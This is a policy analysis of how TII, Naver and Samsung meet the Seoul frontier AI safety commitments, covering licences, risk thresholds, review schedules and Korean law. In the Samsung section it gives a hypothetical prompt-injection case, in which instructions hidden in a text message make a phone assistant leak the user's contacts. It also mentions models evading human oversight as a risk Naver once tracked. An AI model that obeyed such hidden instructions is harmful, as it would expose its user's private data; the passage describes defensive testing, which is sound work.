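The closest thing the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) has to a general safety rule is the licence for its models. TII's *Terms and Conditions* (2024) gives users a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" right to copy, change and distribute a Falcon model free of charge. In return, they must follow TII's acceptable use policy. Anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version, must impose the same restrictions on the next user. TII provides the model "as is", and users assume the risks of using it.

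Technology Innovation Institute's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024) prohibits users from breaking the law, exploiting or harming "minors and/or living beings", spreading verifiable falsehoods in order to harm others, or defaming and harassing people. The policy does not mention weapons or cyberattacks, but building a biological weapon or shutting down a hospital's computers would plainly violate it. These rules apply to users and do not commit TII to finding out whether a model could help with such acts.

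TII can tighten the policy after a release, since the licence binds users to its latest version. TII could presumably sue a company that ignored the new rules. That threat may deter an identifiable business to some extent, but it would hardly deter a terrorist group running a copy of the model offline.

Under an earlier licence, anyone who wanted to offer Falcon 180B as a hosted service had to apply to TII for permission, so TII could at least identify some of the larger operators. The general licence of December 2024 has no such condition.

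The notes on individual models also mostly leave risk assessment to users. Technology Innovation Institute's *Model Card for Falcon-7B*, from the first generation, lists "production use without adequate assessment of risks and mitigation" as out of scope. There is some evidence that TII did safety training itself. NVIDIA's *tiiuae / falcon3-7b-instruct*, which describes a Falcon 3 model, includes safety data among the 1.2 million examples used after the main training, but does not specify how many were safety examples.

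### Falcon-Emirati and undertakings I to IV

On 7 October 2026, TII launched Falcon-Emirati, a language model built on Falcon-H1-Arabic for the Emirati dialect, along with a speech recognition model and one that reads Arabic documents. Hacid was still presenting the three as TII's newest work in mid-November. Few people would expect Falcon-Emirati to be dangerous, and the undertakings do not strictly apply to it if it is not frontier AI. It is still a useful test of how much TII tells the public about a release.

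**Undertaking I: risk assessment.** Gulf News' *New Abu Dhabi AI models speak Emirati, transcribe six languages* reports a score of 84.83% on Alyah, a benchmark of everyday Emirati speech, figurative expressions, heritage and poetry. Neither that article nor Technology Innovation Institute's *Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic* (2026), which describes the underlying model, includes a test for severe risks. *Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic* gives results for Arabic language, culture, dialects and science. It also warns of bias, invented information and weaker performance on very long texts, and tells users not to rely on the model alone for medical, legal or financial decisions. TII has therefore assessed some ordinary risks and told users about them.

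The 7-billion-parameter version of Falcon-H1-Arabic scored about 92% on one part of an Arabic benchmark for science and mathematics. TII trained it on an almost equal mix of Arabic, English and multilingual material, partly to keep its ability in science and computer code. Training a model further on Emirati poetry would not necessarily remove that ability. As a further step, a developer could do a basic assessment by asking the finished model questions about dangerous biology and hacking, then comparing its answers with those of an older model that others had already tested.

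TII has not published the thresholds described in Undertaking II, the levels of capability or risk that would be intolerable. Without them, even good test results would not settle whether a model was safe enough to release.

**Undertaking III: mitigations.** The Falcon-H1-Arabic write-up recommends "appropriate guardrails" before anyone uses the model in production or for sensitive purposes, which again leaves safeguards to users. It describes two rounds of training after the main one, meant to improve how the model follows instructions, handles long documents and converses. Either round could also teach the model to refuse dangerous requests, but the write-up does not list this as an aim. TII offers Falcon-Emirati through its own Falcon Chat platform, where it could filter requests and watch for misuse, but the launch announcement does not describe any such measures.

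**Undertaking IV: what happens at a threshold.** TII has published less on this undertaking than on the other three. It has no published threshold, and therefore no published process for what happens when a model reaches one, and no named person or committee responsible for stopping a release. ATRC could presumably order TII to hold a model back, but the public cannot know what would lead it to do so.

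### Open weights and the timing of assessment

It is not entirely clear whether Falcon-Emirati's weights are open. The launch announcement mentions access through Falcon Chat, while Al Bayan's *«قمة دبي الدولية للمكتبات» تناقش تحديات الذكاء الاصطناعي واللغة العربية*, a report on a demonstration at a Dubai library summit, calls the Falcon models open. Falcon H1R, a model for mathematics, code and step-by-step reasoning, is clearly open. According to Technology Innovation Institute's *TII Launches Falcon Reasoning* (2026), anyone can obtain it from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models.

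Suppose that six months after such a release, a researcher discovers that the model can write working attacks on industrial control systems once it is fine-tuned and connected to hacking tools. If TII ran the model only on its own servers, it could block those requests or switch the model off the same day. With open weights, TII could delete the download page and amend the acceptable use policy, but every existing copy would still work.

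TII's preference for small models makes this harder. Some Falcon 3 models run offline on a laptop, so no cloud company sees the requests. This helps people without expensive hardware or a good connection, and organisations that want to keep their data private. But it also means that assessment before release has to cover what users might do to the model later, with better tools than TII had during testing.

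Openness also has safety benefits. Aaraj argues in Computer Weekly's *UAE’s TII challenges big tech dominance with open source Falcon AI models* that open release supports transparency and encourages responsible use. Outsiders can test an open Falcon model for dangerous abilities without asking TII, and can do so more thoroughly than with a model behind a company's interface. But they can start only once the weights are released, so their findings can improve only the next model.

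### The defence that Falcon is not frontier AI

TII's best defence is that the undertakings cover only models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, and that Falcon models do not. On the definition alone, this argument is strong. TII compares its recent models mainly with small and medium-sized open ones. It compared Falcon H1R, which has 7 billion parameters, with models from Microsoft, Alibaba and NVIDIA that have 14 to 47 billion. None of these was close to the leading systems of January 2026.

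Given its stated strategy, the institute might also reasonably feel that a policy designed for OpenAI or Anthropic has little to do with it. When the institute launched Falcon H1, Aletihad quoted Al Bannai as saying that leadership in AI was no longer about "scale for the sake of scale". Hacid told WAM that the Falcon family shows how to build advanced AI without vast computing resources.

But small size is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. TII's main claim for Falcon H1R is that it beats models several times larger. Parameter count also leaves out the amount of training data. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (small pieces of text) in the training data. For Falcon 2, with 11 billion parameters and 5.5 trillion tokens, this gives about 3.6 × 10²³ operations. For the later 7-billion-parameter Falcon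 3, trained on 14 trillion tokens, it gives about 5.9 × 10²³, roughly 60% more.

A more serious difficulty is that TII signed the commitments. Its newest model in May 2024, Falcon 2, had 11 billion parameters, far fewer than Falcon 180B. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE releases new AI model to compete with big tech* presented Falcon 2 as a possible rival to the models of large technology companies, but TII knew its size and test results better than the press did. If TII's models were too weak to count when the framework was due, they were probably too weak when it signed. The promise to publish had no exemption for companies behind the frontier.

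The argument also leaves open who decides that a model is not frontier AI, and how. A company that relies on the exemption has to compare its models with the best available and repeat the comparison as both improve. TII could have published a short framework for doing this, with the models it uses for comparison, the tests for biological and cyber abilities, and the results that would trigger a fuller assessment before it released any weights. G42's framework already has a similar rule for presuming that a weaker model is below its thresholds.

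TII could also have started from METR's draft example, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, which METR offers as an illustration and not as a recommendation. Even a two-page framework stating that no Falcon model was close to a threshold, and explaining how TII knew, would have given outsiders something to check.

G42, in the same emirate, published its framework on time, but more than fourteen months after the deadline, TII had published nothing that METR or Stelling and colleagues could count as a framework.

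## Naver: a 2024 framework and its 2026 rewrite

Naver runs South Korea's leading search engine and develops the HyperCLOVA X family of language models. It published its safety framework on 17 June 2024, less than four weeks after the Seoul commitments and almost eight months before their deadline. On 7 July 2026 it issued version 2.0, which mainly covers the safety of consumer services. The new version does not mention loss of human control or biological and chemical weapons, and it drops the promise to review the most capable models every three months.

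### Ties to the South Korean state

Naver's largest shareholder is the National Pension Service, a public fund. It owned 9.2% of the company in April 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *If You Had Followed Just a Year Ago, You'd Be Rich*. That stake gives the fund votes but is far too small for control. In July 2026 Naver agreed to issue $1 billion of new shares to NVIDIA, with payment due on 30 October. Lee (2026), in *NVIDIA Becomes Naver's Third-Largest Shareholder*, put NVIDIA's expected stake at about 4.5%, behind the pension fund and BlackRock but ahead of Naver's founder.

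Some of Naver's senior people have moved into government. In June 2025 President Lee Jae-myung chose Ha Jung-woo as his senior secretary for AI. Ha had headed Naver's Future AI Center, which contributed to the 2024 framework. A month later Han Seong-sook, a former Naver chief executive, became minister for small businesses and start-ups. These appointments may make the government more sympathetic to Naver, but they also mean it has officials who know what to ask about the company's models.

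Naver lost one of its ties to the state in January 2026. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) reports that on 15 January the science ministry eliminated the team led by Naver Cloud, the company's cloud subsidiary, from the national project to build Korean foundation models (large general-purpose models that other products build on). Naver Cloud had passed the benchmark tests but failed the originality requirement. It acknowledged using an image-processing component from Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's open model family. The company said it was not considering another attempt, according to Digital Today's *Naver Cloud not reviewing second bid for national AI project*.

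The team's place in the project had material value while it lasted. The state gives the chosen teams graphics processors, money for data and the right to call themselves a "K-AI company", according to *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026) by the law firm Shin & Kim. In 2025 the government spent 15 billion won on building training data for the five original teams, according to Shin & Kim's *「독자 AI 파운데이션 모델」 프로젝트로 확보한 AI 학습용 데이터 29종 본격 개방* (2026).

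### The two risks and the review schedule

Naver (2024) built its original framework around two risks, loss of control and misuse. It defined loss of control as AI systems "causing severe disempowerment of the human species", and misuse as using an AI system to develop "hazardous biochemical weapons" or otherwise using it against its original purpose. These risks correspond to the two examples in the ministers' statement at Seoul, whereas G42 has no threshold for loss of control or chemical weapons. G42 does cover cyberattacks, which Naver's framework mentions only as one topic of a public red-teaming event.

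For loss of control, Naver used a "risk assessment scale" with three classes of AI. Frontier AI has the highest capabilities available now or within a few years. Naver aimed to evaluate it every three months, or sooner if its performance increased sixfold. Hyperscale AI, the class below, had no evaluation cycle. Naver would decide how often to evaluate "future AI" once it knew what such systems could do.

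A model's class therefore determined whether Naver had to review it at all. Two months after publishing the framework, Naver (2024) described HyperCLOVA X, in a single sentence, as "a frontier AI model" and as the world's third hyperscale generative model. The first description would require a review every quarter and the second no review. Naver apparently considered its best model to be frontier AI. If so, it could not easily argue, as TII could, that the Seoul commitments never applied to its models.

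The sixfold trigger is hard to apply to performance, because a model that answers 40% of test questions correctly cannot improve sixfold. Naver suggested using training computation as an indicator instead. By the rule of thumb used above for the Falcon models, training computation is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A new model with twice the parameters and twice the data would need four times the computation, which would not trigger an extra review. A model with 2.5 times as much of each would need 6.25 times the computation, so Naver would have to evaluate it early.

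A developer can make a finished model much better at hacking with little computation, by giving it software tools or training it briefly on worked examples, so measuring computation misses some improvements. The quarterly review was a sensible safeguard because it took place every three months, however the model had improved.

But the scale only set when Naver would evaluate a model. It did not specify the tests or what result would be intolerable. It also had no rule for what Naver should do if a quarterly review found that a model could evade human oversight. It therefore fell well short of the thresholds in undertaking II.

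### How the 2024 matrix decided on deployment

Naver handled misuse with a "risk assessment matrix", which did attach consequences to a finding. The matrix sorted systems by purpose and by how much they needed safety guardrails.

| Purpose | Low need for guardrails | High need for guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| General | Deploy, then monitor | Withhold until additional safety measures are in place |
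| Special | Open only to authorised users | Do not deploy |

Suppose Naver trains a model for a special purpose, such as designing chemical compounds, and wants to sell it to materials companies. If testers conclude that the model needs few guardrails, Naver may offer it only to authorised users, perhaps after checking each customer's identity and laboratory. Naver gave a similar example when it announced the framework, saying it would open systems for developing biochemical materials only to people with specific qualifications.

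If the testers find that the model readily designs nerve agents, its need for guardrails is high and Naver does not deploy it. If Naver then uses the same model to power a general chatbot, the purpose changes and the system moves to the top right of the matrix. Naver withholds the chatbot until safeguards against the dangerous chemistry have proved effective, such as training the model to refuse such requests and filtering its answers. Naver may then release the chatbot and monitor it.

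It is less clear whether "do not deploy" was final. Naver said in the announcement that it would hold back any system that needed extensive safety measures, whatever its use, until the company had adequately reduced the risk. On that reading, even the compound designer could eventually go on sale. Both readings are compatible with undertaking IV, which allows deployment once the remaining risk is below the threshold.

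The matrix was easy to follow, but its outcome depended mostly on whether the need for guardrails was rated "low" or "high", and Naver gave no test for telling them apart. Two teams could rate the same results differently and reach opposite decisions on release. The matrix also covered only deployment, although under the Seoul commitments a company that cannot reduce a severe risk should stop developing the model too.

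### Why the 2024 framework scored 10%

Stelling and colleagues gave this framework 10% overall, eleventh of the twelve and ahead of only Cohere's. It scored 7% for risk identification, 7% for risk analysis and evaluation, 8% for risk treatment and 18% for governance. Only the governance score was near the median for its dimension (20%).

Most of the marks Naver lost were for missing detail. It gave no measurable sign of approaching loss of control and only a vague one for misuse, so it scored 10% for describing its thresholds in words and 0% for quantifying them. It also scored 0% for measures to protect model weights from theft, for explaining how testers would bring out a model's full abilities, and for promising to share results with the public or tell the government when a model had reached a threshold. Its policy on halting scored 10%, partly because it did not cover development.

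The matrix scored 50% as a procedure for deciding on release. Naver scored 90% for both the frequency of its evaluations and the role of a board committee in overseeing risk. G42 scored 0% on the board committee criterion, although its overall score was more than twice Naver's.

The mark for frequency was based entirely on the quarterly review and the sixfold trigger. Under the study's weights, it accounted for about 4.5 of the 8 percentage points that Naver scored for risk treatment. Without it, the risk treatment score would have been about 4% and the overall score about 9%. Stelling and colleagues scored the 2024 text, and their study, like METR's December 2025 index, predates version 2.0.

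### What version 2.0 keeps and drops

Naver (2026) bases the new framework on three "subjects of protection" (users, members of society and the AI service ecosystem) and three "protected values" (life and physical safety, economic value, and freedom from unjust discrimination). Combining them produces nine categories of risk. For example, a shopping assistant that steered users into bad purchases would threaten economic value for users, while one that treated sellers unfairly could harm the service ecosystem.

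A terrorist attack planned with a chatbot would presumably fall under the category covering the life and physical safety of members of society. Naver says it has refined the misuse risks from 2024 into risks that may arise within services, so it has not necessarily dropped this one. But the category is broad enough to include bad medical advice, and the document does not identify weapons as something to test for.

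The new impact assessment matrix classifies services by whether they belong to a "special domain", how broadly people will use them, and how much they could affect the subjects and values on the list. Naver promises an impact assessment before launch and continuing evaluations afterwards for high-impact special-domain services. It will prepare suitable safety measures in advance for low-impact special-domain services and for general services with a high expected impact. General services with a narrow scope and a low impact also get safety measures, but for these Naver relies more on responding to problems after launch.

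Naver changed what it means by "special" in the 2026 rewrite. In 2024, its example of a special use was biochemical weaponisation. The 2026 special domain covers areas that use "high-impact AI" under South Korea's AI Basic Act. The Act defines this as AI that may significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights in specified sectors such as energy, healthcare, nuclear power, transport and education. A draft decree under the Act adds criteria for deciding whether a system qualifies, according to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*.

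Under the new matrix, the hypothetical compound designer might count as special and require an impact assessment before launch if Naver sold it to a hospital group. If Naver sold it to a paint manufacturer, it might count as general, even though it could design the same nerve agents. Naver would still have to prepare safety measures if it expected a high impact, but the matrix does not require it to withhold the product or restrict who can buy it. Naver promises to determine whether each service meets its "safety standards", but it does not publish those standards or specify what happens to a service that fails them.

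The table compares the main promises in the two versions.

| Subject | June 2024 | July 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of human control | One of two named risks | No mention | Gone |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Named as misuse | No mention; misuse becomes a set of service risks | Gone as a named risk |
| Scale with hyperscale, frontier and future AI | Decides which models need review | No equivalent | Gone |
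| Review every three months | For frontier AI | "Ongoing" evaluation with no interval | Gone |
| Extra review after sixfold growth | For frontier AI | No equivalent | Gone |
| Rule against deployment | In the matrix | No equivalent | Gone |
| Access for authorised users only | For special-purpose systems | No equivalent | Gone |
| Monitoring after release | For deployed systems | Continuing evaluation, informed by user feedback | Survives |
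| Final decision | Board or its risk management committee | Board's risk management committee | Survives |
| Safety unit | Future AI Center | AI Safety Center, founded in March 2026 | Replaced |
| Outside advice | Work with universities and other partners | Adds independent experts for evaluations and key decisions | Stronger |
| Public reporting | No regular report | Regular publications, including an AI Safety Progress Report | New |

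Governance is the best part of the new version. Service teams apply the framework with guidance from the AI Safety Center. The center and a risk management working group both sit in the office of the chief responsibility officer, and the board makes the final decisions. The center is to remain independent while supporting the service teams. This role is clearer than the one the 2024 framework gave the Future AI Center, which was a place for teams to discuss potential risks.

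A company-wide consultation process called CHEC 2.0 connects the framework to individual products. The original CHEC, from 2022, dealt with ethics, and Naver has now added safety. The process runs from planning a service to evaluating it after launch, so product teams should encounter safety questions early, while the design is still easy to change.

### Naver's reasons for the change

Signatories to the Seoul commitments may change their approach if they are open about it and give reasons in public updates. Naver has partly done this. It published the new version, presented it at a forum in Seoul the next day and gave three reasons: it is building AI into its existing services, those services increasingly combine several models, and the AI Basic Act has changed the regulatory environment. Song Dae-seop, who leads Naver's AI safety policy, said at the forum that the task had grown from making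 one model safe to running services used by tens of millions of people. *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework* (Lee, 2026) also describes a move from a single standard centred on performance to one that considers context, use and impact.

Services are worth assessing because a model that is safe on its own may become dangerous when a company connects it to payments, private messages or another model. A test of the model alone would miss the problem. The same model may also need stricter safeguards in a health service than in a restaurant guide.

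These are weak reasons to stop reviewing models on a schedule. Naver writes that "It is no longer enough to consider the safety of an AI model alone", which implies adding a check to model review rather than replacing it. Naver also didn't need a new framework to cover services, because the Korean text of the 2024 version already defined AI systems as including both models and services (Naver, 2024). Naver could have added the nine categories and kept the quarterly review.

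Naver has publicly explained its new direction, but the new document does not list what was deleted. Naver does not acknowledge or explain the removal of the three-month review, the sixfold trigger or the loss-of-control scale. Stelling and colleagues make the general point that, without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weaker commitment.

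Version 2.0 also refers to its predecessor as "ASF Beta", a label that appears in neither the 2024 document nor its announcement. Naver still hosts the older text. The hosted copy lists the AI Safety Center as its manager, so it must date from March 2026 or later. Naver has not said that the old promises remain in force alongside the new ones, and it describes version 2.0 as its framework for responding to changes since the "Beta".

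### Evidence that Naver used the frameworks

If HyperCLOVA X was frontier AI, eight quarterly reviews were due between June 2024 and July 2026. Naver never promised to publish them, so the lack of published reviews does not prove that it skipped any. However, version 2.0 does not mention any reviews, though it would have been a natural place to describe what Naver had learned from them.

Naver did test its models for other harms. In August 2024 it described regular red-teaming in 14 areas, including hate speech, violence, bias, factual errors and copyright infringement. It also applied SQuARe, KoSBI and KoBBQ, Korean datasets on sensitive questions and social bias, to HyperCLOVA X. This work is worthwhile and an English-language benchmark could not replace it, but it does not show that Naver measured whether a model could help someone make a weapon or could itself escape human control.

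The company's first technical report on HyperCLOVA X cannot show whether Naver applied the framework either, because it came out in April 2024, two months before the framework. A better test came in December 2025, when Naver (2025) announced two new models, one for reasoning and one that handles several kinds of input and output, and released the latter as open source. Under the 2024 matrix, Naver had to judge before this release that the model was general-purpose and needed few further guardrails, since it cannot limit downloaded weights to authorised users. A short statement of that judgment, with the date of the latest quarterly review, would have shown outsiders that the framework had affected a release.

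Naver has kept some of its organisational promises. In the reissued copy of the 2024 framework, Naver (2024) promised to build the framework into CHEC and give its safety governance a more concrete structure, and it has done both through CHEC 2.0 and the AI Safety Center. Naver says it applied CHEC 2.0 at every stage, from design to launch, of AI Tab, a search service introduced in June 2026. This is its most specific claim so far to have implemented CHEC 2.0, but it comes from the company and concerns a consumer product. Findings from that review, or a case in which CHEC 2.0 delayed or changed a service, would be stronger evidence. The AI Safety Progress Report is an obvious place to publish them.

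### The AI Basic Act and its compute threshold

The AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, divides the law into three tracks: transparency requirements for generative and high-impact AI, safety requirements for frontier models, and additional governance duties for high-impact systems in sensitive areas. The safety requirements are in Article 32 and apply to what the enforcement decree calls high-performance AI, as Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains.

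A system counts as high-performance if its developer trained it with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing. The draft decree also required the system to meet criteria that the science minister would set based on technical progress and the degree of risk. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reported that the ministry would finalise the decree largely as drafted.

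Developers above the threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, manage safety incidents and submit the results. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a draft notice that sets out these duties in more detail and adds reporting deadlines. The duties are close to undertakings I and III of the Seoul commitments, but the law makes them compulsory and requires developers to report to the government, whereas the Seoul commitments only call for sharing information with trusted actors "as appropriate". Enforcement has started, but fines are temporarily suspended.

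Naver's known models are almost certainly far below the threshold. In September 2025 the ministry said that no Korean or foreign model met it, according to The Asia Business Daily, though that may well be out of date for foreign models. Naver's entry in the national competition, HyperCLOVA X Seed 32B Think, has 32 billion parameters. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, Naver would have needed about 520 trillion tokens of training data to reach 10²⁶ operations. The five national teams together built about 1.56 trillion tokens of data with state money for the first round. Even with 14 trillion tokens, the amount TII used for a Falcon 3 model, training would have taken about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, less than 3% of the threshold.

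In July 2026 Naver announced that it was moving HyperCLOVA X to NVIDIA's open Nemotron 3 Ultra models, which it would develop further with its own data. The draft decree counts cumulative training computation, which could include NVIDIA's as well as Naver's. If it does, NVIDIA's computation could eventually put Naver over the legal threshold. In the same month as the announcement, Naver dropped the sixfold trigger, which could have caught a switch to a much larger base model.

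The rules for high-impact AI are more likely to affect Naver now. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists duties that include giving meaningful explanations of results, having a plan to protect users, ensuring human oversight, keeping documentation, and trying to assess the effects on fundamental rights before putting the AI into a product. Version 2.0 follows this part of the law closely, with a special domain, impact assessments and a promise to tell users about generative AI.

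Naver cites the Act as a reason for the rewrite, and the law probably pushed its attention towards services, because its own legal exposure lies there. But the Act does not prevent a company below the threshold from reviewing its models for severe risks, as Naver promised to do in 2024. Since July 2026, neither the Act's compute-based safety rules nor Naver's current framework has expressly required the company to test whether a new HyperCLOVA X model of the present size could help with biological weapons or lead to a loss of human control.

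## Samsung: a framework for consumer devices

Samsung Electronics, the other South Korean signatory, trains its own generative AI models under the name Gauss. In February 2025 it published a five-page safety framework for AI that runs on consumer devices. The framework has no threshold for severe risk, no condition for stopping development and no rule for protecting unreleased model weights. Samsung links the framework to the Seoul AI Business Pledge, a broader promise it made in the same week as the Seoul commitments.

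### Ties through shares and computing power

The National Pension Service held more than 5% of Samsung in April 2026. According to the Asia Business Daily, Samsung and another chipmaker, SK hynix, accounted for 54% of the recent growth in the fund's Korean shareholdings because demand for memory chips had soared. The value of the fund's stake in Samsung therefore depends much more on the company's chips than on its language models.

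Samsung also did not lead a team in the national project to build Korean foundation models. Asia Business Daily's *Fierce Competition Ignites for Sovereign AI Development* lists the leaders of the fifteen teams that applied in July 2025, and Samsung is not among them. It therefore never held the position that Naver Cloud lost in January 2026.

Samsung's ties to the state are closer in computing infrastructure. Asia Business Daily's *Samsung SDS Consortium Finalized as Operator for National AI Computing Center Project* reports that in May 2026 the science ministry confirmed a consortium to build a 2.5 trillion won national centre with 15,000 AI chips. Samsung SDS, the group's IT services company, leads the consortium, which includes Samsung Electronics. State policy banks had examined whether they could help fund the centre through equity and loans, according to Digital Today. In July Samsung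 SDS also began supplying graphics processors to university and institute researchers under a ministry programme.

In these projects, Samsung companies provide computing power for national use. The contracts may give officials influence over a data centre, but there is no sign that officials have gained any influence over Gauss through them. The South Korean government would have to pass a law or persuade Samsung to get it to publish a framework, which Abu Dhabi would not have to do with TII.

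### Two processes and a four-phase test

Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* has two main processes. The first, data and model governance, begins before training. Samsung plans what data it needs, monitors how it acquires the data, verifies and records it, and then registers it. Model cards and data cards help staff keep track of models and datasets. Samsung also uses a safety checklist and assesses fairness, transparency and accountability.

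The second process is safety evaluation and red teaming. Samsung uses public benchmarks to measure toxicity, bias, truthfulness and general reliability, and its testers attack the system to find security weaknesses. The work has four phases: planning, analysis and design, evaluation and testing, and operation and maintenance.

Suppose Samsung is preparing a phone assistant that reads messages and drafts replies. In the planning phase, testers and developers might identify the risk that a stranger could hide instructions in a text message to make the assistant reveal the user's contacts. In the second phase, the testers choose benchmarks and comparison models and design the attacks. They then run manual and automated tests in an isolated environment and send interim reports to the developers. In the last phase, if an attack has worked, the developers choose a remedy, such as retraining the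 assistant or using a safer model, and the evaluation team plans a new assessment.

This is a sensible way to find and fix a product flaw. If the same tests showed that the assistant could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, the developers could retrain it and the testers could try again. But the framework does not specify how much dangerous help would be too much, or what Samsung would do if retraining failed.

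The comparison with other models can show that Samsung's model is no worse than its rivals, but it doesn't solve this problem because the rivals may be dangerous too. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could allow a whole industry to weaken its standards. Their warning is about the companies whose frameworks they scored, but it also applies to Samsung if it relies on the comparison to decide what is safe.

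Four components support the two processes: management of models and systems, a data platform, technical tools, and internal governance. The framework describes each in only a sentence or two. The AI Strategy Team manages the framework with other departments and updates it as laws change.

Samsung describes its governance in more detail in *Implementing our AI Ethics Principles*, a web page last updated in June 2026. An AI Governance Council brings together the AI Strategy Team, Samsung Research and the compliance team, and important issues go to an AI Strategy Committee chaired by the chief executive. A safety concern can therefore reach someone with the authority to delay a product, although the page does not specify when the committee must require a delay.

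The same page lists a wider range of risks than the framework, including misuse of what a model generates and "dangerous information", which could cover instructions for making weapons. "Dangerous information" is the closest Samsung comes to naming a severe risk, but the page does not define the phrase or give any test results for it.

### Comparison with the eight undertakings

The table compares the text of Samsung's framework with the Seoul commitments, as archived by AGORA.

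| Undertaking | What Samsung's framework contains | Match |
|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks | Safety assessment of every model and periodic evaluation during its life; no mention of outside evaluators | Partial |
| II. Set thresholds | No threshold for severe risk | None |
| III. Describe mitigations | Retraining or choosing a safer model; security for data, but no rule for unreleased weights | Partial |
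| IV. Act when a model reaches a threshold | A new assessment after a fix; no condition for stopping development or deployment | None |
| V. Keep improving | Processes change in response to laws and regulations | Slight |
| VI. Assign responsibility | AI Strategy Team and internal policies | Partial |
| VII. Report on implementation | Reports to developers; no promise of public results or disclosure to government | None |
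| VIII. Explain outside involvement | No explanation | None |

The match on undertaking I is weaker than it looks. The framework mentions "malicious attacks" in the context of an attack on Samsung's AI system, but the Seoul commitments also cover attacks that someone carries out using the AI system, such as breaking into a power company's network. A model that resists every attempt to steal its user's data could still be very good at helping that user steal data from other people.

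One possible remedy in Samsung's framework comes close to meeting Undertaking IV. Developers can respond to a bad result by selecting a safer model to deploy, which may mean that the dangerous one is not deployed. But the framework does not require this at any level of risk, and it does not limit further development of the rejected model.

Samsung's framework has no rule on securing model weights, which matters even for small models. Samsung promises to secure the data used in training and deployment, but this is different from protecting the finished weights against theft before release. After release, anyone who can break into a phone's storage may be able to copy the model stored there. Samsung can replace the model on most phones with a software update, but it could not recall a copy someone had already extracted.

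### How METR and SaferAI classify it

METR's index lists Samsung's document separately from the twelve published frameworks and calls it "an on-device AI Safety Framework". METR used the same wording in an earlier version from March 2025, within weeks of the Paris summit, and kept it through at least December.

In its comparison of the twelve frameworks, METR mentions Samsung only in a footnote, which gives Samsung and IBM as examples of companies that published "similar documents" in response to the Seoul commitments. This is more favorable than Samsung's treatment in the index, because METR counts the document as a response to the commitments, if not a full one.

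The SaferAI study does not score Samsung. Stelling and colleagues also left Samsung off their list of companies that published nothing, without explaining why.

Samsung's document is hard to call a framework for severe risks because it doesn't identify any. A lack of capability thresholds would not be enough to separate it from the twelve frameworks, since METR finds none in three of them, including Naver's 2024 framework. But Naver's framework named loss of human control and biochemical weapons as risks, and Samsung's names neither.

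### The Seoul AI Business Pledge

Samsung made a second promise, the Seoul AI Business Pledge, on 22 May 2024, the day after the governments announced the Seoul commitments. Fourteen companies joined the pledge at a forum held alongside the summit. Six were South Korean: Samsung, Naver, Kakao, KT, LG AI Research and SK Telecom. The others were Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. Cisco joined that August, according to the text of the *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024) in "The World and Japan" Database.

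The pledge is much broader than the Seoul commitments but less demanding on severe risks. Its first part, on responsible development, calls for internal policies to identify risks, use the results of evaluations and respond to safety incidents. Companies should also consider external evaluations where appropriate and work towards ways of identifying AI-generated content, such as watermarks. The second part, on innovation, includes support for start-ups, internships and links with universities. The third, on sharing the benefits of AI, includes services for vulnerable people.

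The science minister, Lee Jong-ho, described the pledge as a voluntary commitment to "responsible AI development and benefit-sharing" (The Korea Times, *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum*, 2024). It does not require companies to publish a safety framework, set a threshold or withhold a dangerous model, and it has no deadline.

Samsung's framework fits this pledge fairly well. Its red-teaming process identifies vulnerabilities and feeds the results back to developers, much as the pledge calls for. On its ethics page, Samsung says that it fulfilled its commitments under the Business Pledge at the Paris summit in February 2025, "including the announcement of its AI Safety Framework". Its account of the Seoul summit does not mention the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

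The UK government's announcement, however, lists Samsung Electronics among the sixteen companies that agreed to those commitments. It includes statements from thirteen of them, but none from Samsung. The omission means little, because the announcement has no statement from Naver either, and Naver published its framework within a month.

Samsung could not fully separate the two promises. Signatories of the Business Pledge recognise the Frontier AI Safety Commitments by name and undertake to work towards responsible development in line with them. The timing of Samsung's framework also connects it with the commitments. The pledge set no deadline for publication, but the commitments set the Paris summit as theirs, and Samsung announced its framework there.

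Samsung has not publicly explained the difference. It may have written a single document to answer both promises and later credited it to the one it fitted better. Alternatively, different departments may have handled the two promises, with the ethics page reflecting only one of them.

### A device policy or an unmet promise

Samsung can reasonably argue that the framework suits its business. Business Standard's *Samsung plans to double devices powered by Google Gemini to 800 mn* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini largely powers the Galaxy AI features, which had reached about 400 million Samsung devices by the end of 2025. Google has its own safety framework, with thresholds for severe risks. If Samsung's own models mainly summarise messages or control appliances, its customers are most likely to face problems with privacy, bias and security.

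But Samsung also makes models that run in the cloud. In November 2024, three months before the framework, it introduced the second generation of Gauss. Asia Business Daily's *Smarter 'Gaus' Released... Samsung Electronics Unveils 2nd Generation Generative AI Model* (2024) describes one version, Balanced, that runs in the cloud and another, Supreme, that builds on it and aims for the highest performance. Samsung (2026) confirms in a summary of its training data that it trains its own generative AI. Because the framework covers on-device AI, it is unclear which rules apply to the cloud models. It is also unclear whether Samsung puts Gemini through the same tests before connecting it to a customer's messages and photographs.

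The case that Samsung did not meet its commitment is stronger. Samsung agreed to publish a framework "focused on severe risks", and a policy on toxicity, bias and data protection is not such a framework, even for a company that sells phones. Samsung could have kept the device policy and added a short section on Gauss Supreme, explaining how far it was from the most capable models and what increase in ability would lead Samsung to test it for weapons or cyberattack capabilities.

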